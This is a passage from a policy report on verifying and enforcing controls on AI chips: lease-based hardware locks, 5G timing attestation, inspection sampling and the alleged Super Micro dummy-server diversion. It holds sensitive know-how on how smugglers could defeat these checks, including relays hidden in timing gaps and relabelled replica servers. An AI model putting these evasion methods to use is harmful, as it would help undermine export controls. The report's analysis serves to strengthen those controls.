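Existing chips may also have little secure memory for recording used licences, perhaps tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 bits would need each licence to cover about 18 days to run for five years. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

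*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this second method into the chip's circuits, because a firmware lock has single points of failure that a skilled attacker could target. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as addition, and stop it when that block's allowance reached zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

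### Why 5G CATS dropped key erasure

PowerCATS times a chip's replies over the power line. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PowerCATS, the chip keeps a key in protected memory and releases it only after a successful check. If a check fails, the chip overwrites the key and can never again decrypt the code it needs to start.

This is a severe penalty for a smuggler, but with the 99.9% time limit and hourly checks, half of all honest chips would also lose their keys within 29 days because of ordinary delays. A looser limit would reject fewer honest replies, though it would not help a chip that could not reply at all. To lose only 1% of honest chips in five years, the verifier could reject no more than one honest reply in about 4.4 million. Each extra millisecond of tolerance would also let a smuggler relay the chip's replies over another 100 kilometres of fibre.

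5G CATS therefore never erases a long-term key. Each round works as follows:

1. At a random time, the verifier sends a nonce through the approved site's base station to the radio in the chip's package.
2. The chip returns an encrypted reply with its identity and the identity of its base station.
3. The verifier checks the encryption, the message number, the base station and the response time.
4. If everything passes, it sends a signed lease with an expiry time. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the chip stops when its current lease expires.

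The chip resumes work after the next successful round. A watchdog in the package lets the lease lapse if the challenges stop arriving, so cutting the radio link also stops the chip.

### What the simulation covered

Rajaraman and colleagues tested the timing in a network simulator. They ran 1,000 rounds in each of 20 simulated cells, with one chip 300 metres from the base station, a clear line of sight and no other traffic. They compared ordinary 5G settings with a low-latency profile that lets the chip transmit every 1.25 milliseconds instead of every 10.

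| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.3 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Time limit, which 99.9% of honest replies meet | 56.4 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Gap between the fastest reply and the limit | 39.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Longest relay that could hide in the gap | About 3,900 km | 260 km |
| Honest chips locked by permanent erasure | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
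| Honest chips stopped for more than one round under leases | Not reported separately | None |

The gap matters because when a relayed chip happens to answer quickly, the time left over can cover the relay's delay. Ordinary 5G makes this easy because a chip has to wait for its turn to transmit, and a reply delayed by a relay often goes out in the same turn as it would have without one. Relays of up to 750 kilometres added less than a millisecond to the median response time.

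The low-latency profile rejected every reply relayed across 300 kilometres, but only 27% of those relayed across 150. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A smuggled chip using a 150-kilometre relay would still get a lease in 73% of rounds, so refused leases alone would take away little more than a quarter of its computing time. A separate rule flags any chip that misses nine rounds in 1,000, and it would flag this one after about 33 rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues leave it to the system's operator to decide how to respond to a flag.

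Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate the leases. They worked out afterwards what each rule would have done with the response times from the relay tests, using time limits fitted to the same data. They specified a check of the chip's base station against the phone company's records but did not simulate it. The simulator lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should make replies faster, but it also assumed an empty cell and perfect radio conditions, which probably made replies too fast. The researchers therefore don't claim that a real cell would do better or worse.

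The simulation did not include power cuts or verifier outages, so its results for honest chips cover only late replies. It is also unresolved how the verifier could measure a site's normal response times without the owner interfering. The owner could slow the replies during calibration to get a looser time limit.

### How long a lease should last

In the replayed data, a chip that passed a round received a lease that lasted until the next one. With hourly rounds, an honest chip would lose about nine hours a year to chance. Some training jobs need every chip at once, so one missed check would stall the whole job. Among 1,000 chips, this would happen in 63% of rounds. If each lease lasted for two rounds, a chip would stop only after two misses in a row, and the job would stall about once every six weeks. This assumes that misses are independent.

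Leases must be much longer to keep chips running through an outage. The next table uses two outages described earlier, the 15-hour Amazon fault and the ten-day recovery from the CrowdStrike update. It assumes that every chip had just renewed its lease when contact ended, and that the chips could still run.

| Lease | Honest chip stopped in a 15-hour outage | Honest chip stopped in a ten-day outage | Extra work from 1,000 disconnected chips | Share of a five-year working life |
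|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 hours | Almost 10 days | 1,000 chip-hours | 0.002% |
| 1 day | None | 9 days | 24,000 chip-hours | 0.05% |
| 7 days | None | 3 days | 168,000 chip-hours | 0.4% |
| 30 days | None | None | 720,000 chip-hours | 1.6% |
| 90 days | None | None | 2.2 million chip-hours | 4.9% |

Each day of protection for honest owners also gives a violator a day of computing. For export controls, this is a good tradeoff even at 30 days. A buyer who expected five years of work from a smuggled chip would get less than 2% of it, and would be unlikely to pay a smuggler's price. This holds only if the lock is hard to bypass and BIS does not renew the lease by mistake.

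A treaty body would have more reason to prefer short leases. In 30 days, 10,000 disconnected chips could do 7.2 million chip-hours of forbidden training, and stopping them afterwards would not undo it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that owners with three-month licences could ignore a new rule for three months. But frequent renewal is a burden, especially for sites that stay offline. The same paper suggests a data diode, a one-way link that would let licences in without letting data out.

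Renewing a lease well before it expires would ease the problem. If BIS issued 30-day leases every week, a chip that missed a renewal would still have at least 23 days left on its lease. BIS could write to the owner and arrange a visit in that time, and most accidental faults would be over before the chip stopped.

Long leases help less after a power cut if the chip's remaining allowance is erased when it loses power. In Petrie's embedded design, every security block restarts with an allowance of zero, so a site whose electricity returned before its network would stay shut. He suggests delivering licences by satellite link or on storage devices. The licensing service would also need a lot of capacity. In his example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day.

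Leases could also settle disputes about chips that a government says it has lost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this the "missing chips problem". If the other parties could confirm that nobody was issuing licences for the missing chips, it would matter much less whether the government was telling the truth. But proving that nobody has secretly signed a licence is harder than proving that someone has.

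### Slowing down instead of stopping

A restricted mode reduces the harm to honest owners by leaving the chip partly usable. A flexHEG chip could enter this mode if it failed to reach a trusted landmark server or if its rules expired because the owner had not installed an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months.

A restricted chip could run more slowly, work only in a small cluster with a limited connection to the outside, or run only workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. In an outage, a cloud company could then keep answering its customers' questions with an approved model, but it would have to pause training new ones.

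A violator would get the same concessions indefinitely. A chip slowed to 10% of its normal speed for five years does as much work as one running at full speed for six months. That is about six times what a violator would gain from a 30-day lease followed by a complete stop. For export controls, BIS might therefore combine a slowdown when the lease expires with a complete stop some weeks later.

That combination would give up the main political attraction of a restricted mode, the promise that nobody can ever switch the chip off completely. The promise also has a technical drawback, because if the fallback rules are irrevocable, the authorities can't force owners to repair a flaw in them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such a fallback as very hard to build into early versions.

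### The kill-switch dispute

Whoever issues the permissions gains power over the chips. An authority that ran the landmark servers could shut down a particular owner's chips by ignoring their requests, or threaten to do so to win concessions on something else. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips contact the servers anonymously, so that the authority couldn't single anyone out. They concede that the authority might respond by ignoring every anonymous request.

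Their other remedy is for chips to accept permissions from servers run by several states. If permission from any one of three states is enough, all three have to refuse before a chip stops. This protects owners well, but a single lenient state could keep diverted chips running. If all three have to give permission, any one of them can stop everybody's chips. Requiring two of the three is a compromise that might suit a treaty, but it suits export controls less well because the United States is very unlikely to let China's servers renew leases for chips smuggled into China. The United States might share the power with allies instead, but that may not reassure a buyer who distrusts Washington.

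The second objection is that a lock creates a new target for attackers. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It called such controls a gift to hackers and noted that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also warns that people could die if a chip stops in a system without a proper backup.

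Both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a lease check doesn't have to read any of the owner's data. Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but BIS could publish the terms of a lease in the export licence.

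But Clipper and leases both concentrate risk in a few keys. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock every chip, and destroying all copies of the key would disable every chip once its lease ran out. Petrie's embedded design would split the key among several parties who have to sign together, keep backups in different places and use separate keys for different batches of chips. An attacker could still try to take down the licensing service, but a long lease would give engineers time to restore it. Limiting locks to specialised AI chips would keep the locks out of most medical and radar equipment, though hospitals may rent computing from data centres that use such chips.

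The third objection is commercial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's statement came after China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports. Transformer argues that neither delay-based location checks nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch. That answers the objection to tracking but not to leases, which do stop a chip. Petrie's 2024 paper offers a better commercial argument, that a reliable lock might persuade the US government to allow sales it would otherwise forbid.

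Nvidia's new tracking requirement for neoclouds doesn't include a lock, and neither do the on-site inspections that Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, but one simpler measure, a cloud company suspending a customer's account, as ready to use. Suspension works only on rented chips, and the customer can move to a provider in another country. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware lock could be ready within a year, but new hardware takes years to design, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Owners of existing chips would have little reason to install a lock voluntarily, so he suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

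## Inspections: the steps after an alarm, their cost and their limits

Without such a lock, a chip that doesn't respond can keep working while BIS tries to find it. BIS could start by repeating the challenge, which costs almost nothing, and might end by sending inspectors to the building, which can require a foreign government's permission. Avellar and Grunewald recommend similar layers, with delay-based checks running all the time, periodic video checks to corroborate them, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports and anomalies.

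### From a retry to a referral

The table lists the steps in order of cost and intrusiveness. The deadline for returning chips comes from Avellar and Grunewald, and the other times are estimates.

| Step | What it can establish | Likely time | What a refusal or failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | The chip works and, if the verifier times the reply, roughly where it is | Minutes to days | Only that the silence continues |
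| Letter to the owner | The owner's account, which BIS can check later | Days | Some suspicion, more if the owner usually answers |
| Outage records | An outage happened | Days to weeks | Little by itself, because some faults leave no record |
| Video directed by an auditor | Equipment with the right labels appears to be in the building | Hours, once scheduled | A reason to visit |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | The owner can produce those chips at short notice | 24 to 48 hours | A reason to visit soon |
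| On-site inspection | The chips are genuine and present that day | Days to months, depending on the host country | Strong suspicion if the owner refuses, much less if the government does |
| Licence suspension or referral to prosecutors | Nothing new about the chip | Days for a suspension, years for a prosecution | Does not apply |

BIS wouldn't have to take every step. If a silent chip's serial number turned up on a Chinese resale site, BIS would do better to go straight to an inspection, because a letter would mainly warn the owner.

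Outage records can explain why an attestation is missing, but they don't show where the chip is now. The cheapest way to check is a video walkthrough, in which staff at the site carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. Because software can now generate a convincing fake video feed in real time, Avellar and Grunewald want the auditor to give unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code the auditor has just read out. The camera should also add a signed time and location to the recording.

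An auditor could strengthen the video by sending a nonce during the call and having staff run it through one of the servers on screen. A correct reply would show that the owner has access to the genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the room, because the server could forward the nonce to a chip in another country. The auditor would therefore still have to time the reply.

In a return request, BIS picks random serial numbers from its register and tells the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check the chips and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. The method works on chips that are broken or in storage, which can't answer a challenge. But each office would need secure storage and people who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number,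 so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They rate return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective, but describe these ratings as their own judgement, not test results. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET concluded instead that neither mail-in nor video inspections are secure enough to rely on.

The value of a return request depends largely on whether the deadline leaves time to bring the chip back from abroad. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with two days' notice might be able to return a chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the parcel, but the smuggler could take the chip to the approved site before the courier arrived. The smuggler would still have to pull the chip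 out of a working server in China and smuggle it across a border twice each time BIS drew its number. Return requests therefore make smuggling more expensive even when they don't prove where a chip has been.

BIS could use both methods, though they are better at raising suspicion than at removing it. BIS would have good reason to visit an owner who can't show a chip on camera or send it by courier. Producing the chip makes diversion less likely, but BIS should keep the case open until the chip reports normally or an inspector has tested it.

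Suspending sales to a customer limits the damage while BIS investigates, though it doesn't show what happened to the missing chips. BIS can lift the suspension if the chips turn up. A referral needs much stronger evidence than a suspension. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Department of Justice to indict the suspects and, if they are abroad, to have them extradited. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors file a report on each site, with photographs that record the time and place. If a case reached court, prosecutors would also want the verifier's log of unanswered challenges.

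### Why pings come first

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. The finding therefore holds across the range of guesses about costs and smuggling that went into the model, but it might not hold outside that range.

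By a rough calculation, pings can check chips far more often than visits can for the same money. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Suppose there are a million chips at 1,000 sites and a visit costs $10,000, an invented figure. For $10 million a year, BIS could either visit each site once or run a network of servers that challenges every chip every hour. A smuggler who moved chips the day after a visit would have a year before the next one. Adding chips also adds little to the cost of the servers, whereas new sites need new visits. CSET likewise expects pings to scale better as the number of chips grows.

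An inspection is much more likely to uncover a diversion when it follows an alarm. In the earlier grace-period example, about one chip in 2,000 on the whole register was diverted, so an inspector choosing chips at random would have to check about 2,000 to find one diversion. Among chips that had been silent for two weeks, 91% were diverted, so about nine in ten visits to check on them would uncover one. This is a good argument for CSET's recommendation of a centralised ping system with physical inspections to investigate its leads.

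CSET also warns that pings have serious shortcomings, which it thinks have had too little attention. A visit could solve some of these problems. For example, pings can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, but an inspector knows which one they are visiting. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

Neither pings nor inspections show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every ping and inspection would show them in the right place. To investigate that, an auditor would have to examine the cloud company's billing records and its logs of which customers used which machines. Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits for use if BIS limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell.

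The benefit of either method is also hard to measure. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says the exact amount is unknowable. The simulations counted only expected detections, so they leave out smugglers who are deterred from trying.

### How many chips to check

At a large site, inspectors can't test everything by hand. Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips at a data centre and 500 of them have gone. If replicas fill the empty places, counting boxes will not reveal the loss, so inspectors have to test individual chips. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being one that is still there. The chance that 59 chips in a row are all present is

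0.95^59 = 4.8%,

so checking 59 chips will reveal at least one gap with a probability of just over 95%.

The sample has to be much larger if fewer chips are missing.

| Missing from a site with 10,000 chips | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A sample of this kind is good at catching large-scale diversion but would probably miss a theft of ten chips. Inspectors should choose the sample themselves from BIS's register after they arrive, because an owner who knows it in advance only has to bring back the missing chips that are in it. If 500 of 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of 59 would include about three of them.

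But BIS may not have a suitable list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings record what companies have shipped over time, not what is at a site now. Only data centres with a special authorisation, called Data Center Validated End Users, have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner claims to have there.

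One missing chip doesn't prove diversion either. At the replacement rate seen at Delta, an honest site with 10,000 chips would return about 45 faulty ones a year. If nobody had updated the register, a sample of 59 would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors should ask for the manufacturer's return record for each missing chip before concluding anything.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every replica. If they recognised only half, they would have to check 119 chips instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one. If they only read serial numbers and every replica had a good copy of the right label, no sample would be large enough.

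Asking a site to return a few randomly chosen chips also gives weak evidence. If 500 of its 10,000 chips were missing, a request for 10 would have only a 40% chance of including a missing one. To reach 95%, BIS would have to request 59, which is more than the site would normally replace in a year. Avellar and Grunewald argue that random returns would add little to the number of chips that data centres already swap out, but that is true only if BIS requests a few.

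With attestation, BIS can use much smaller samples because it knows which chips to ask about. In the earlier example of a power cut, 60 chips were still not attesting two days after the others had resumed. Suppose the owner says that a voltage surge destroyed all 60, but actually sold 30 of them. If BIS picks five of the 60 at random and asks the owner to send them by courier, there is a 97% chance that the five include at least one of the sold chips. A chip that the surge did destroy can't sign anything, so Nvidia would have to examine it to confirm that it was genuine.

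BIS should still test a few chips that report normally, in case an owner has extracted their keys.

### The dummy servers

The best-documented attempt to fool chip inspectors is the alleged Super Micro scheme. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

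Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking physical replicas, for inspection. Some of the same dummies were allegedly prepared later for Commerce Department inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate at work in the warehouse, where they allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

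*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team had put some shipments on hold and two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted. One of the two allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

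The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro says it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, they show the weakness of serial-number checks. Anyone who can make a sticker can copy a serial number. But a replica has no signing key, so a machine that answers an inspector's new nonce with a valid signature from the registered chip cannot be a replica. Because attestation takes longer, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen a site quickly and attestation of a running chip to confirm the result.

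Inspectors would have to guard against relays, because a box in the rack could pass the challenge over the internet to the real chip in China. They could prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network, checking for hidden radio links and sending the challenge from their own laptop. A machine in the room could still answer with an extracted key, which is Tee and Happel's concern. A fingerprint based on the chip's physical quirks would help detect this, if the method works as well on thousands of chips as it did on 24.

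Chips are harder to test in a warehouse than in a data centre, because the servers are in boxes and the building may not have the electricity or cooling to run them. But inspectors would not need to run many. If every server were a dummy, one test would expose the fraud, and if half were, five tests would have a 97% chance of doing so. Inspectors could choose five boxes and accompany them to a working data centre nearby.

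Inspecting older chips takes extra preparation. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation in its Fleet Intelligence software only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The indictment also covers H100s and H200s, from the earlier Hopper generation. An inspector would have to challenge those through Nvidia's confidential-computing tools, on a server with the right firmware and drivers.

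Remote attestation might have raised the alarm before anyone visited the warehouse, but only if new chips had to send their first report by a set date. Otherwise, the buyer could have registered all its servers as offline, because chips in storage aren't expected to report. BIS could set such a deadline. A customer that kept buying chips when none of its earlier purchases had ever come online would then stand out, whether or not the labels in its warehouse matched.

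The case also bears on who should inspect and how. One defendant allegedly impersonated a law firm's assistant, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want companies to submit their representatives' names and credentials beforehand, so that inspectors can check them at the door. An auditor was allegedly friendly, which is a reason for BIS to assign auditors itself instead of letting the seller or buyer choose. The work with the hair dryer allegedly took place before the inspectors came, which supports Rehman's argument for visits at random or at very short notice.

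### Who can get through the door

BIS has few resources for any of this. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave a gap, partly because BIS uses outdated technology. The money also has to pay for licensing. In April 2026 Bloomberg examined how staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS could slow American chip exports, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). If BIS is short of staff to approve sales, it will find it hard to spare many to check on them afterwards.

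The number of inspectors limits how sensitive the alarms can be. Suppose BIS had ten inspectors for AI chips and each could visit 40 sites a year, for a total of 400 visits. With hourly challenges, the nine-miss rule described earlier would produce about 70 false alarms a year, and the inspectors could follow up all of them. With a challenge every minute, it would produce about 4,200, and they could follow up fewer than one in ten, even if they spent no visits on real diversion. Retries, letters and video calls are therefore useful mainly because they reduce the number of cases that need an inspection.

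BIS could have more sites inspected by using outside staff, such as the accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald favour. Nvidia already checks products at customers' sites, and Voltgrid News reports that it is setting up a team to assess the national-security risks of its customers. Chip companies know their hardware best, but they want to keep selling to the customers they would be inspecting. BIS could let them handle routine visits and send its own inspectors, or an auditor it had chosen, to sites that had failed an earlier step.

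Even with enough staff, BIS needs permission to inspect. It can make access for inspectors a condition of an export licence, so that an owner who refuses is in breach. But a US licence doesn't give American officials the right to enter a building in another country. The host government can refuse, delay the visit or insist on sending its own officials. C4ADS concludes that closing the enforcement gap will need sustained coordination between BIS and its partners in the region.

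BIS should treat a refusal by the owner differently from a refusal by the government. An owner who turns inspectors away when the government has agreed to the visit is probably hiding something, even if it is only a commercial secret. If the government blocks the visit, the owner may be willing to allow it. BIS's 60-day policy for blocked checks still puts pressure on the owner, who may lose access to American goods because of the government's decision. The policy can be justified as a way to limit risk, since BIS can't tell where the chips are, but a blocked visit isn't evidence of the owner's guilt.

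Needing the host country's consent also makes it harder to surprise the owner. If BIS has to ask a ministry weeks ahead, someone there may tell the owner, who then has time to prepare. BIS could avoid this by negotiating a standing agreement that allows a certain number of visits a year at, say, 48 hours' notice. The United States has some bargaining power, because it could approve larger shipments to countries that agree.

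Return requests rank in the middle of the list, but they have an advantage where no agreement exists, because the chips come to the embassy and no American official has to enter the data centre. A host government could still forbid its companies to comply, but it would have to intervene to do so, whereas it could block a visit by leaving the request unanswered.

### Inspections under a treaty

A treaty body would have a firmer right of entry than BIS. A host country can usually turn BIS away without breaking any promise, but governments that joined a treaty would consent to inspections when they joined, and refusing to admit inspectors would break the treaty.

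The treaty body's position would be weaker in other ways. BIS investigates companies, often with some help from the local government, but under a treaty the government itself may be the suspect. A letter from a state-owned electricity company confirming a power cut would then be much weaker evidence, because its writer would work for the government under investigation. That government could also control the network carrying a video call. The cheap steps would therefore settle fewer cases, and the body would need to send people sooner.

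The body would have no embassies to receive returned chips, so it would need secure laboratories in or near each member country. It also could not suspend export licences unless the treaty gave it control over the supply of chips. It could report a violation to the member states, which would then have to agree on what to do.

Inspectors might include citizens of a rival country, and a data centre holds valuable secrets, such as trained models. The host government could reasonably demand that inspectors bring no equipment able to copy those secrets. But the inspectors would be unwise to rely on a laptop their hosts supplied, so the two sides would have to agree on a device in advance, and each would want to examine it before and after the visit.

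Smaller losses also matter under a treaty. Smuggling 500 chips out of a site of 10,000 would concern BIS, and a sample of 59 would probably reveal it. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s, so 17 missing chips could be enough for a violation. Inspectors would have to test about 1,600 of the 10,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 17 were gone. A treaty body with such a low limit would do better to challenge every chip automatically and have its inspectors investigate the ones that don't respond.

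Even a perfect inspection of a declared site would not find missing chips that are running in another building. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA then began using a much broader range of information about each country. Inspectors looking for missing chips could likewise use information on electricity use, purchases of cooling equipment and whistleblower reports, any of which might give them an address to visit.
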